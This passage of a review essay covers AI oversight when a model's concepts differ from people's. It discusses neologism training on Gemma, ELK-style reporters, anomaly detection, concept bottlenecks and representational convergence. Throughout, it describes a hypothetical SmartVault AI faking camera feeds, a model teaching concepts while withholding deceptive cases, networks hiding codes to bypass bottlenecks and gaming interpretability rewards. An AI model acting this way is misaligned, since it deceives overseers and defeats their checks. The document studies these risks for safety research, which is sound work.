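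It is also unclear how foreign these concepts were. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero often combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways and is more flexible than human players about which to apply. Grandmasters already understand space, king safety and active pieces, so the only new thing they had to learn may have been when each matters more than usual. A concept with no familiar parts would be a harder test of whether people can learn what a machine knows.

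### What successful teaching would have to show

In 1988, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie proposed a standard that includes the missing comparison. A program meets his weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong criterion if it can also state what it has learned in symbols that people can read. It achieves *ultra-strong machine learning* if it also teaches people what it has learned, and they then do better than they would by studying the same data alone.

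Most modern systems aim only at the weak criterion. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) mentions early programs that produced comprehensible rules for predicting part of a protein's structure. Deep networks such as AlphaFold 2 predict structures far better, but often without an explicit theory that a biologist could study.

For AlphaZero, Michie's test would require a second group of grandmasters to spend the same time on the same positions without seeing its moves. If both groups improved equally, practice would explain the result. Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), using a program that learns logical rules about relationships. People couldn't work out a rule from the examples alone, but could apply it correctly once they saw the program's definition. This supports the idea that a concept can be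 easy to learn even if it is hard to discover. However, the program expressed its rules as short logical statements that people can read, which neural networks don't do.

### Giving a machine's concept a name

The grandmasters learned the concepts from moves, without having words for them. In most other fields, an overseer would want to ask questions about a concept and combine it with others. Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose coining new words, or *neologisms*, that people and models can both use. They accept that a long description in existing words might always be possible, but think it would be too clumsy. Without the word "house", it would be hard to talk about houses, and we couldn't form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse".

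A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. To teach a model a new word, Hewitt and colleagues add a new embedding and put the word into a set of prompts, each paired with a preferred response and a rejected one. Training adjusts the new embedding to make the preferred responses more likely, so the word comes to stand for whatever distinguishes them from the rejected ones. Because nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before when the word isn't used.

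The first experiment tried this on Gemma, a language model from Google, by replacing "ensure" with a new word in requests for responses of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. The original model never met the length requirements in the test, but it met them much more often with the new word.

In the second experiment, which tested variety, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, only one of which was correct. Random guessing finds the right number 69% of the time within ten guesses and more than 99% of the time within 40. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number even with 100 guesses. A new word for "diverse", which the researchers had trained on unrelated prompts, made its guesses much more varied.

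In both of these experiments, people taught the model a concept. Only the third drew a concept from the model. Gemma wrote several responses to each prompt and scored them, and the researchers trained a new word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma wrote one in rich, effusive language. When asked for an extremely *not* good response, it warned about hazardous ingredients and refused, a kind of response to which it had often given its lowest scores. The new word had never appeared with "not" in training, so this result shows that the model could combine the word with ordinary language. "Extremely good" responses scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, and "extremely not good" ones scored 3.2.

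This experiment gave people a way to refer to Gemma's concept of a good response, but it didn't test whether they understood the concept. Someone can use a word successfully without knowing what it means, as when a patient asks a pharmacist for a drug by name. A preference for effusive prose is also not a difficult concept. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that naming a concept and understanding it are separate problems.

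In a 2025 follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord, Geirhos and Kim asked models what their new words meant. One model described a word trained on incorrect answers as referring to answers that lacked completeness, coherence or meaning. To test such descriptions, the researchers substituted them for the new words in prompts and checked whether the effect was the same. Some descriptions contained what they called machine-only synonyms, words that people would consider unrelated but that produce similar behaviour in the model. A description can therefore pass the test and still mislead a human reader, so it is important to test readers' understanding as well.

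### Learning by conversation

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Been Kim and others define *agentic interpretability* as a conversation over several turns in which a model actively helps a person understand it. To do so, the model tracks what the person knows and where they are confused. The idea comes partly from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that people learn best from tasks that are slightly too hard to do alone but manageable with guidance. For example, if a player understands sacrifices but not slow positional play, a chess tutor based on AlphaZero might next choose a puzzle on positional play.

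An examiner could test whether the conversation had worked by asking someone who had discussed Gemma's concept of a good response to predict how Gemma would score new ones. If the machine's own answers are unavailable, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring how well the person does at a task the concept should help with, such as winning at chess.

If flowery responses in the test cases are usually also accurate, a person who thinks Gemma gives high scores to flowery language and one who thinks it gives them to accuracy will make nearly the same predictions. To find out who is right, the examiner needs flowery responses that are wrong and plain ones that are correct. ARC's reporters have the same problem when the training cases don't distinguish translation from simulation. It is easier to solve here because researchers can usually get the model's score for any response, whereas they can't look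 up the diamond's true location in the same way.

Kim and colleagues recognise that a model may be unable to explain why it behaves as it does, just as native speakers often can't explain the grammar of their own language. For example, the model that described adding 36 and 59 by the school method would have misled anyone trying to learn how it actually did the sum. They suggest that the person and the model could investigate together, with the person proposing cases and the model responding.

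Experiments with human learners are also slow and hard to repeat, because each person's questions change the course of the conversation. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-in students for faster results. This may help with routine development, but it's risky for studying ontology mismatch. If the teacher and the stand-in have similar training, they may share concepts that people lack. A lesson could then succeed with the stand-in but fail with a person, and researchers who tested only the stand-in would miss the mismatch they were looking for.

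### Noticing that a concept is missing

People can ask for a lesson only if they know there is something to learn. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes one sign that a concept is missing. In its example, someone believes the Earth is flat and describes every location by its distances from the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to increase when the other decreases, but a descending diver gets closer to both poles. The person has no concept of depth, so they see a contradiction between the two concepts they do have.

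Parisini and colleagues look for such contradictions in a network by comparing the directions for two human concepts with the direction for a feature extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into separate features. They measure the similarity of each pair of directions on a scale from −1 to 1. If the similarity between the two human concepts is a, and their similarities to the feature are b and c, then the three directions are *frustrated* when b × c has the opposite sign to a.

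As an invented example, let a be −0.8, so the two concepts normally oppose each other, and let b be −0.6 and c be −0.5. The product of b and c is +0.30, so the feature moves both concepts in the same direction when they should move in opposite ones. The strength of the frustration is 0.30. The score for a pair of concepts is the highest strength across all features.

The choice of similarity measure can change the result. Parisini and colleagues use a measure that gives most weight to differences that affect a model's answer when the model is nearly undecided. They simulated a treasure hunt 50 times on a round Earth and 50 times on a flat one. Under their measure, frustration was significantly higher on the round Earth, as it should be, but a standard geometric measure showed no significant difference.

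They also tried the method on real data. One task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. One model used only positive and negative sentiment, and another also used the intensity of the sentiment, which tends to rise with both. The other task was to tell gulls from terns in photographs, where the missing concept was whether the wing had a solid pattern. Adding the missing concept reduced frustration in both tasks, but the evidence was only just significant by the usual standard (p = 0.0488).

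In each case, the researchers knew the missing concept and deliberately left it out. They haven't shown that the method can find a concept that nobody has. If it did, it would identify a feature in the network, and people would still have to work out what the feature meant.

A low score doesn't prove that nothing is missing, either. In the flat-Earth version of the treasure hunt, depth still affects whether the treasure is within reach. But it has no effect on the distances to the poles, so it doesn't make them contradict each other. A thief's method of tampering with a camera could likewise be unrelated to every concept the SmartVault's owner uses.

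### Using lessons for oversight

Chess has features that made the AlphaZero study possible and that few other subjects share. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim points out that every game has a clear result, ratings show who the best players are, and a quiz can show whether they have learned something. Good doctors, by contrast, often disagree. AlphaZero's record also gave the grandmasters a strong reason to trust its moves before they understood them. An overseer who learns a model's concept of a "safe plan" may have no comparable record, and could learn the concept perfectly without finding out whether the plans it describes are safe.

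The AI that teaches people its concepts may also be the one they suspect of deceiving them. Suppose the SmartVault's AI taught its owner the concept "secure" but left out every example of a faked video. The owner could then predict the AI's answers on similar examples and still be wrong about plans that involve faking the video. Kim and colleagues say that agentic interpretability may be the wrong tool for a deceptive model, and that inspecting its internal activity directly may be better when the stakes are high. They also suggest combining the two by having researchers alter parts of the network while the model explains what is changing. A dishonest model would then have to keep its explanation consistent with what the researchers could see.

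The chess study avoided much of this danger because the researchers, rather than AlphaZero, extracted the concepts and selected the examples. This is a safer approach to oversight than a friendly conversation with the system, but it requires tools that can find the important concepts without the system's help.

Time is another limit. If a person needed a week to learn each concept, 1,000 concepts would take about 19 years, and developers might replace the model several times before they finished. People could divide the work, as scientists and doctors already do. Overseers would then depend on specialists, but this is a familiar problem. Several specialists could learn the same concept independently and compare their judgements.

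People can also test a concept by using it. An engineer who learns a model's concept of metal fatigue can predict which parts will crack, then check which ones do. If the predictions are better than those of engineers who had the same data but not the lesson, the concept is useful whether or not the lesson was honest. This test works only when people can eventually see what happened. The owner of the SmartVault, for example, can't confirm a lesson about hidden tampering by looking at the camera.

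## The case that oversight can work without shared concepts

Overseers may not need to learn a model's concepts. Hospital directors can't follow most of what their surgeons know, but they can find out whether the patients survive. On this view, an overseer needs reliable answers to a limited set of questions in human terms, and the rest of the model's ontology can stay unexplained. To get those answers, researchers have suggested asking only narrow questions, checking results instead of reasons, making models work through human concepts, and watching for unusual activity inside a model without interpreting it.

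### Asking only narrow questions

Christiano and colleagues call their version *narrow elicitation*. It covers questions that the person asking already understands and that have a clear answer for anyone who knows what is happening. The AI doesn't have to explain new concepts, but important things may happen that people have no way to ask about.

People mainly need to know why the world looks normal to them. Suppose every camera shows healthy people going about their lives. The ordinary explanation is that the people are healthy and the cameras work. But the cameras might be pointed at a video, the people might be actors, or tiny computers might control some of the people's neurons. In all these cases, someone has to do extra work to make things look normal. An honest reporter must then say that the ordinary explanation is false, even if it doesn't explain what is really happening.

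The method can detect interference only when the interference contradicts an explanation people have. If Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says seven, she expects no reason beyond chance. Christiano and colleagues would let the reporter answer "chance" even if tiny machines in Bob's brain had affected which number he chose. If she asks him for the capital of France and he says Paris, she assumes that he remembers it. If a machine had replaced the part of his brain that held this memory, a reporter that said he had learned the answer at school would be plainly wrong.

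Questions about long-term plans are harder, because judging a distant future may require concepts that nobody has yet. Christiano and colleagues suggest leaving those judgements to people's later selves. You would use narrow questions to compare possible versions of yourself tomorrow, such as one who has eaten and one who has missed a meal, and choose which one you would rather trust with decisions. The AI would predict whom that person would choose, and so on down a long chain, and then pick the action the last person would like best. Its predictions could be rough, because it would need to know little more than that these people will want to be safe and to have resources they can use once they have decided what they want.

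A clever manipulator could corrupt this chain without anyone noticing. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips shows you a ten-second advertisement, and five years later you devote yourself to making paperclips. No narrow question would expose the advertisement, because you don't understand how it worked. Christiano and colleagues would have the AI consider many advertisements you might have seen, all of which look equally harmless to you now. If only one in a thousand leads to a passion for paperclips, it will barely affect the average of your possible later opinions.

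Averaging can also give the wrong answer. If most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, the average opinion across those mixtures would be mad too. The AI would therefore need to prefer conditions similar to those people are used to. Christiano and colleagues called the approach their best guess and said it needed much more work.

Narrow elicitation still requires a direct translator. An AI might represent a room as constantly changing fields, with no variable for a chair that stays the same. It must be able to tell its overseer whether someone swapped the chair for an identical one at 7:05. Restricting the questions means fewer concepts need translating, but it doesn't shorten the translation of "chair" or "diamond".

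One of ARC's ideas for shortening these translations was to specify a concept by a few facts about it. A reporter attached to a predictor that represents the world as quarks might start with only the information that diamond is some rare arrangement of quarks, comes from the Earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly. The training process would look for an arrangement that fits these facts. This partial description might be shorter than a human simulator, which has to contain everything people believe about diamonds. But the search could still return the human simulator, since its answers fit the same facts. Developers would need a simple way to exclude it in advance, and ARC didn't have one.

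### Interpreting ratings from people who are mistaken

Developers also use ratings to learn what people want, and people rate what they believe they are seeing. In a 2017 experiment by Amodei and others, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching video sometimes gave it good ratings when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers had known that these evaluators believed the hand was grasping the ball, they could have treated the ratings as approval of grasping instead of hovering.

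Lang and Forré (2025) turn this into a theory in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They assume a person judges an event by a set of features, and the event's value is the sum of each feature's strength multiplied by how much the person likes that feature. The person rates the event using the strengths they believe are present, while its true value depends on the actual strengths.

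Suppose the vault's owner values a safe diamond at 10 and a broken door at −4. The owner watches a video in which nothing seems wrong, believes that the diamond is safe and the door intact, and scores it 10. A second video shows a safe diamond and a broken door, and the owner scores it 6. Developers who know what the owner believed about each video can work out both values from the scores. If they later learn that a thief in the first video swapped the diamond for a glass copy without breaking the door, they can correct the first score from 10 to 0, whereas ordinary training would have rewarded the theft.

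The ratings have to cover videos that are varied enough to separate the values the owner places on different features. If the owner only ever sees videos with both a safe diamond and a broken door, developers can learn from a rating of 6 only that the two values add up to 6. The values could be 10 and −4, or 2 and 4, so developers couldn't predict how the owner would rate a plan that protects both the diamond and the door. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the person's beliefs about what they see span, in the sense of linear algebra, every combination of features that can occur.

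Nobody has a complete list of a person's features, so developers would have to use a substitute. Lang and Forré say that one model of a person's beliefs *covers* the true one if it can represent every set of values and ratings the true one allows. Suppose the substitute has separate features for damage to the left door and the right door, while the owner thinks only of the number of broken doors. The substitute covers the owner's concept, because adding its two features gives the owner's one. Developers can infer the owner's preferences from the substitute if they also have more varied ratings, including some for damage to each door alone.

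Covering requires a linear translation. Each human feature must be a weighted sum of the substitute's features, and the same weights must convert the substitute's account of what the person believes. Developers don't have to write the weights down as long as they exist. Lang and Forré propose building the substitute from a large general-purpose model, partly because sparse autoencoders already use linear maps to extract readable features from such models. They describe the proposal as preliminary, and their results are theoretical.

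A severe mismatch could break the assumption. The number of toffees in a bag is not a weighted sum of the positions of thousands of sticky parts, so if a model had only those variables, the assumption would fail for a person who cares about the number. A model that had also learned from human text might do better, since it would probably have a feature for the count. The method also needs two descriptions of each event, one of what the person believes and one of what happened. A human simulator could supply the first, which would be useful here. The second still has to come from what the model knows about the actual diamond.

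### Checking results instead of reasons

In mathematics, people can sometimes check a result without understanding how anyone reached it. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. If a proof has no gaps and adds no assumptions, the theorem follows, however strange the ideas in the proof are.

AI models now produce mathematics faster than people can read it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model. The collection contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. It came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs,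 according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

The rest depend on human readers, who have had trouble understanding them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The cause may be bad writing rather than concepts that people lack, since Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage.

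A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries about the manuscripts without Lean proofs, which are the majority. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

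A valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof it was meant to formalise is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a faulty proof and asked for the proof in Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took this as a check on the written proof would have wrongly concluded that the written proof was correct.

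They found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's most famous result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in a finite time. The model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to write and check it in Lean, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. One step in the written paper limits how sharply a function can vary. The written version needs m + 4 derivatives of the input to control the function's first m derivatives. The closest Lean version uses a different calculation and needs m + 5, so its result is weaker. Elsewhere, the two versions differ in both a bound and the argument for it.

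Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code supports the theorem but leaves the paper's own argument unchecked, though they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. An overseer who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore ignore the mismatch, but it still matters to a mathematician who wants to learn the method from the paper.

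Even someone who never reads the proof must understand the theorem. If the Lean definition of a fluid were subtly wrong, Lean could accept a valid proof about something else. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. They prove that the general task is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. The result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent experts from checking one particular statement. People had also stated the Navier–Stokes problem carefully long before OpenAI's model worked on it.

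That advantage may not last. Several mathematicians suggested to *Scientific American* that the model itself had posed some of the problems in OpenAI's collection, because they seemed too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at the company to have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If models begin to state theorems using their own concepts, a proof checker can confirm that the theorems are true without anyone knowing what they mean.

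Most decisions have no such checker. To prove that a plan will keep the diamond safe, someone would first have to describe the vault, the thieves and the cameras in formal terms. The proof would then apply only to that description. If the description left out a weakness in the transistors, a thief could exploit it and steal the diamond even though the proof was valid.

A Lean proof that passes the checker can be trusted whatever the system that wrote it was trying to do, provided the checker is sound and the statement proved is the intended one. Other work allows looser checks that also need no shared concepts, such as running software against tests or waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. But tests cover only the cases people include, and a forecast's outcome may be known only after the damage is done. Both checks also rely on measurements, which a system that can fake a camera feed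 may be able to fake too.

### Keeping the model within human concepts

Developers could instead prevent the model from using concepts people lack. In a *concept bottleneck*, one part of a network describes each case using a fixed list of human concepts, and another part makes a forecast from that description alone. For the SmartVault, the list might include "the door is open", "someone is in the room" and "the camera feed is live". An overseer could see which of these led to the forecast and correct any that were wrong.

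The model then loses whatever isn't on the list. ARC's example of plans that repeatedly read one memory location shows how this could affect safety as well as accuracy. Suppose one plan in 100 does this and has a 49% chance of corrupting the camera, while the others have a 1% chance. A model with no concept for the repeated reading can't distinguish the plans. At best it gives all of them the average risk, about 1.5%, and an owner who rejects anything above 5% would approve the dangerous ones. To fix this, someone would have to know which concept is missing and add it to the list.

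A network might also get around the bottleneck by hiding a code in its answers. If it reports how open the door is as a number between 0 and 1, it could use 0.90 for ordinary plans and 0.91 for plans that read the memory location. The second part could learn this code, and the forecast would again depend on something the overseer can't see. Forcing every answer to be yes or no makes such codes harder to hide. But ten yes-or-no concepts allow only 1,024 different descriptions, and plans that share a description must get the same forecast.

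*Imitative generalisation* searches for the changes to people's model of the world that would most improve their forecasts. The changes could be notes, and training would keep only notes that are believable and help people forecast well in cases where the outcome is known. People would then use the best notes to answer questions about new cases. In the SmartVault, a note might explain that the floor sensors give a low reading whenever the pedestal is empty. Because every answer would come from human reasoning, people would not have to trust a separate reporter.

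The notes have to be in a form people can use, and Christiano and colleagues recognise that this may take more resources than letting a network absorb the same knowledge directly. If one readable page raised people's forecasts from 70% correct to 85%, and a million pages of correlations could raise them to 95%, the method would lose the last ten points unless people found a way to use the million pages. AI assistants could read the pages for them, but people would then depend on the assistants' explanations again.

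Christiano and colleagues also considered combining the method with the training penalties meant to favour translation. A strong penalty might force even a bad reporter to contain a direct translator, mixed with shortcuts that help it score well. People could learn the translator and the shortcuts as separate notes, use both to do well in training, and then answer real questions with the translator alone. Christiano and colleagues put the chance of improving the penalties enough for this below 50%.

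A less restrictive option is to train the network as usual but reward it for being easy to interpret. This might make it perform worse. In one small test, image classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues trained mainly on features people can see were less accurate on natural photographs, but that result may not carry over to language models, whose training text is already full of human concepts. The network may also learn to satisfy the developers' measure of interpretability without becoming easier to interpret. If researchers reward it for having a clear "theft" feature, it may keep that feature clear but do the important forecasting elsewhere in the network.

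All these methods face competition from systems without such limits. Christiano and colleagues note that developers could avoid the SmartVault's problems by not building AIs that choose incomprehensible plans based on their predicted results. But they worry that such AIs may be very effective, in which case someone will probably build them despite the danger. A readable model might still sell if it were 1% less accurate, but a much less accurate one would protect only the people who chose to use it.

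### Flagging unusual reasoning without interpreting it

In narrow elicitation, an overseer uses a reporter to find out whether the ordinary explanation for a reassuring video is true. The overseer might be able to learn this without a reporter by checking whether the predictor predicted the video in the usual way, an approach ARC calls *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Developers start with cases they trust, in which the diamond looked safe because it was safe. They characterise the internal process that led the predictor to forecast a diamond in those cases, then reject any new plan for which a different process leads to the same forecast.

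For example, suppose on ordinary nights one unit's activity varies between 2 and 8, and a second unit's activity always stays within 1 of it. For a new plan, the units have activities of 7 and 3. Both values are normal on their own, but a gap of 4 is unusual. Nobody has to know what the units represent to notice this. The first might track what the camera will show and the second what is on the pedestal, or both might belong to some concept people could never learn.

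This would avoid translation, so it appeals to people who expect severe mismatches. The main objection is that an unusual process is not always a bad one. An excellent new way of stopping thieves might also produce a gap of 4, as might a power cut. Developers need a rule for when two processes count as the same, and it has to count a harmless novelty as the same but a faked video as different. If they could state exactly what makes tampering different, they would already have much of a translation.

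False alarms may be tolerable when there are many plans to choose from. Suppose a search considers a million plans, 10,000 of which tamper with the camera. A detector that wrongly rejects a fifth of the other 990,000 still leaves 792,000 of them. Missed tampering is more serious. If the detector catches 99.9% of the plans that tamper, ten get through, and because a faked video can look perfect, the search may rate those ten above every plan that leaves the camera alone. The detector's average accuracy would then be a poor guide to whether the plan the vault carries out involves tampering.

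The trusted cases must also be free of tampering, because the detector would treat the process behind any unnoticed tampering as ordinary. People can reduce this risk by using weak AIs and simple plans, as ARC proposed for training a reporter, but a strong predictor may then handle difficult plans through processes that never occurred in the simple cases. In that case, the detector would reject nearly everything the stronger system was built to do.

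### Where people would still need a translation

Of these approaches, formal proof comes closest to removing the mismatch, but only when people can state exactly what they want proved. Anomaly detection could remove it from a wider range of practical decisions if developers can find a rule that separates tampering from harmless novelty. Narrow questions and belief-model covering leave it in place because they work only if the model's variables can be translated into at least the human concepts that matter. Bottlenecks and readable notes replace the mismatch with a loss of performance, or hide it again if the network learns to bypass them.

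An overseer could use several of these methods together. If a reporter's output is that the diamond is safe, but a detector flags the predictor's forecast as produced in an unfamiliar way, the owner can reject the plan without deciding which is right. Combining the two checks helps only if they can fail separately. A plan would pass both if the detector flagged nothing unusual and a human simulator rated the plan safe, and a search through enough plans may find one like this.

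## Do models' representations converge with each other and with people's?

Oversight would be easier if strong models ended up with concepts that people already have. Models could resemble one another without resembling people, so researchers have to compare models with people as well as with each other.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and captions are like those shadows because both reflect the same world. As they improve, a network trained only on photographs and one trained only on text should therefore come to represent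 the world in much the same way.

Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Each new task rules out representations that don't support it. Many representations can separate cats from dogs, but fewer can also support counting their legs and judging how far away they are. A larger network can also represent more functions, so if one representation is best, two large networks are more likely to reach it than two small ones. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

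None of these reasons depends on human concepts, so the same pressures could also make strong models' representations less like ours. Huh and colleagues reply, in effect, that brains and machines face the same basic problem of extracting the structure of images, text and sounds. But a brain has a limited size and a single lifetime of experience, so its representations may be well short of the best possible.

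Part of their evidence comes from *model stitching*, in which researchers connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a simple adapter. If the combined network works, the adapter is enough to make the two representations compatible. Merullo and others found that a single linear map could convert a vision model's representations into inputs that a language model could use to describe pictures and answer questions about them. This is close to the short translation that ARC's direct translator needs, although it connects two networks and covers only the content of captions and simple questions.

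Huh and colleagues added a comparison of 78 vision models. They grouped them by how many of a standard set of visual tasks each could handle, then measured how similar the models in each group were. The most capable models resembled one another closely, while the weaker ones varied more. They also compared vision models with language models, which required a way to measure similarity between networks that never receive the same input.

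### Measuring similarity

Researchers compare two networks by checking which inputs each network treats as similar. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, and two inputs count as similar if their lists are close. Researchers can't compare the networks unit by unit, because the hundredth unit in one has no particular connection with the hundredth unit in the other. To compare a vision model with a language model, they use pictures with captions, giving the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model.

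*Nearest-neighbour overlap* measures how many of an input's closest neighbours are the same in both networks. Suppose the three pictures closest to a photograph of a lighthouse are A, B and C, and the three captions closest to its caption belong to A, C and D. Two of the three neighbours match, so the overlap for the lighthouse is 2/3. The score for the two networks is the average over all the pictures. Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours and captioned pictures from Wikipedia.

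*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs, not only the closest. For each of two networks, researchers make a table of these similarities and subtract the averages, then measure how well the two tables match. The score is 1 if the tables are identical apart from their scale, and 0 if they are unrelated.

The London Underground map, for example, puts most stations next to the right neighbours but stretches the centre of the city and squeezes the suburbs. It would therefore match an accurate street map better on neighbour overlap than on CKA.

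When Huh and colleagues measured similarity by neighbour overlap, they found that the better a language model predicted text, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models. When they used CKA instead, they found only a very weak trend. They also acknowledged a limit on convergence. Touch conveys the shape of a ball but not its colour, so a network that learned only from touch could never match one that learned from photographs.

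### Similarity that arises by chance

Two networks with nothing in common can still score above zero on a measure of similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculated how large this chance similarity is and found that, for some measures, it grows with the size of the networks. A comparison of small and large models could therefore appear to show convergence where there is none.

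Neighbour overlap mostly avoids this problem. With n inputs, each input has n − 1 possible neighbours. If a second network's k nearest neighbours were random, each of the first network's k neighbours would be among them with probability k/(n − 1), so the expected overlap, as a fraction of k, is also k/(n − 1). For ten neighbours and 1,001 inputs, that is 10/1,000, or 0.01, whatever the size of the networks.

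CKA is more vulnerable because its chance level rises with a network's *width*, the length of the list of numbers it produces for each input. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this chance level based on each network's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways its activity varies. If researchers shuffle the inputs to remove any real connection, the average CKA is the square root of the product of the two effective dimensions, divided by n − 1, where n is the number of inputs. With 1,001 inputs, two networks of effective dimension 100 would score 0.1 on average, and two of effective dimension 400 would score 0.4, even though they have no more in common than the first two.

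Network depth adds to the problem. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network should correspond to which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 144.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues randomly shuffle the captions among the pictures many times, each time repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They then find a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If s is the real score and τ is the threshold, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.15/0.75, or 0.20.

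Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the model families used in the original study. Before the correction, CKA rose steadily, though only slightly, with the language models' ability, with a correlation of 0.86. The correction reduced that correlation to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. Further tests suggested that the models' representations increasingly match in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs are. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

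*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) suggests a possible explanation, which is that networks assign the same attributes to a given thing but weight those attributes differently. A gull and a tern both have feathers and webbed feet and live by the sea, so they are neighbours under almost any weights. How much closer a gull is to a tern than to a penguin depends on the weight given to flying.

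Bangachev and colleagues extracted features from several models with sparse autoencoders. The features often agreed across models better than the raw activity did. Agreement was also higher for common words than for rare ones, and the disagreement seemed to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency. On that pattern, a word 100 times rarer would have ten times as much noise in its representation. Measuring convergence on common words may therefore overstate the agreement about unusual things, where an overseer is more likely to need help.

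### Coarse agreement and fine disagreement

Critics have also challenged the neighbour result. In a set of only about a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle, so two networks can agree just because the set contains no better match. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far larger collections, so that every picture had some very close neighbours.

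For one vision model and one language model, the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours was 0.135 on the original 1,024 pairs, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. With 15 million pairs it fell to 0.008, or less than one in a hundred. That is still far above chance, but the neighbours now differed in kind. For a picture of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's was a caption about the same make of car. Two vision models, or two language models, stayed much more alike as the collections grew.

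The overlap between vision and language did not fall as the collection grew when Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the total. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. They also tested captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions improved the agreement until they reached about 100 to 250 words, but it remained below the agreement between two vision models. Across 55 language models, including newer ones, further gains on tests of reasoning and general knowledge no longer brought a closer match with vision, though the original trend partly continued on two older measures of language ability.

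It's debatable how much this counts against convergence. As Shi and colleagues point out, ten neighbours among 15 million make a much finer test than ten among 1,024, so the original study and the later one measured different things in similar models. For oversight, though, the finer test is often the more important one. A diamond and a glass copy are close neighbours in any broad set of categories. Two models could both represent them as sparkling stones on pedestals and still represent the difference between them in different ways.

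Other researchers dispute the idea that only local structure converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) points out that neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. A fall in CKA alone therefore can't show which of these two differences matters.

They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. If the inputs were towns, a *minimum spanning tree* would be the shortest road network connecting them all. The measure counts how many roads two models' trees share, whatever the roads' lengths. They also made versions of both measures that give less credit when distances differ between the two models. After the correction for chance, the agreement on neighbours and roads remained and generally rose with the models' ability, but it weakened as the researchers required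 distances to match more closely. They conclude that models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances.

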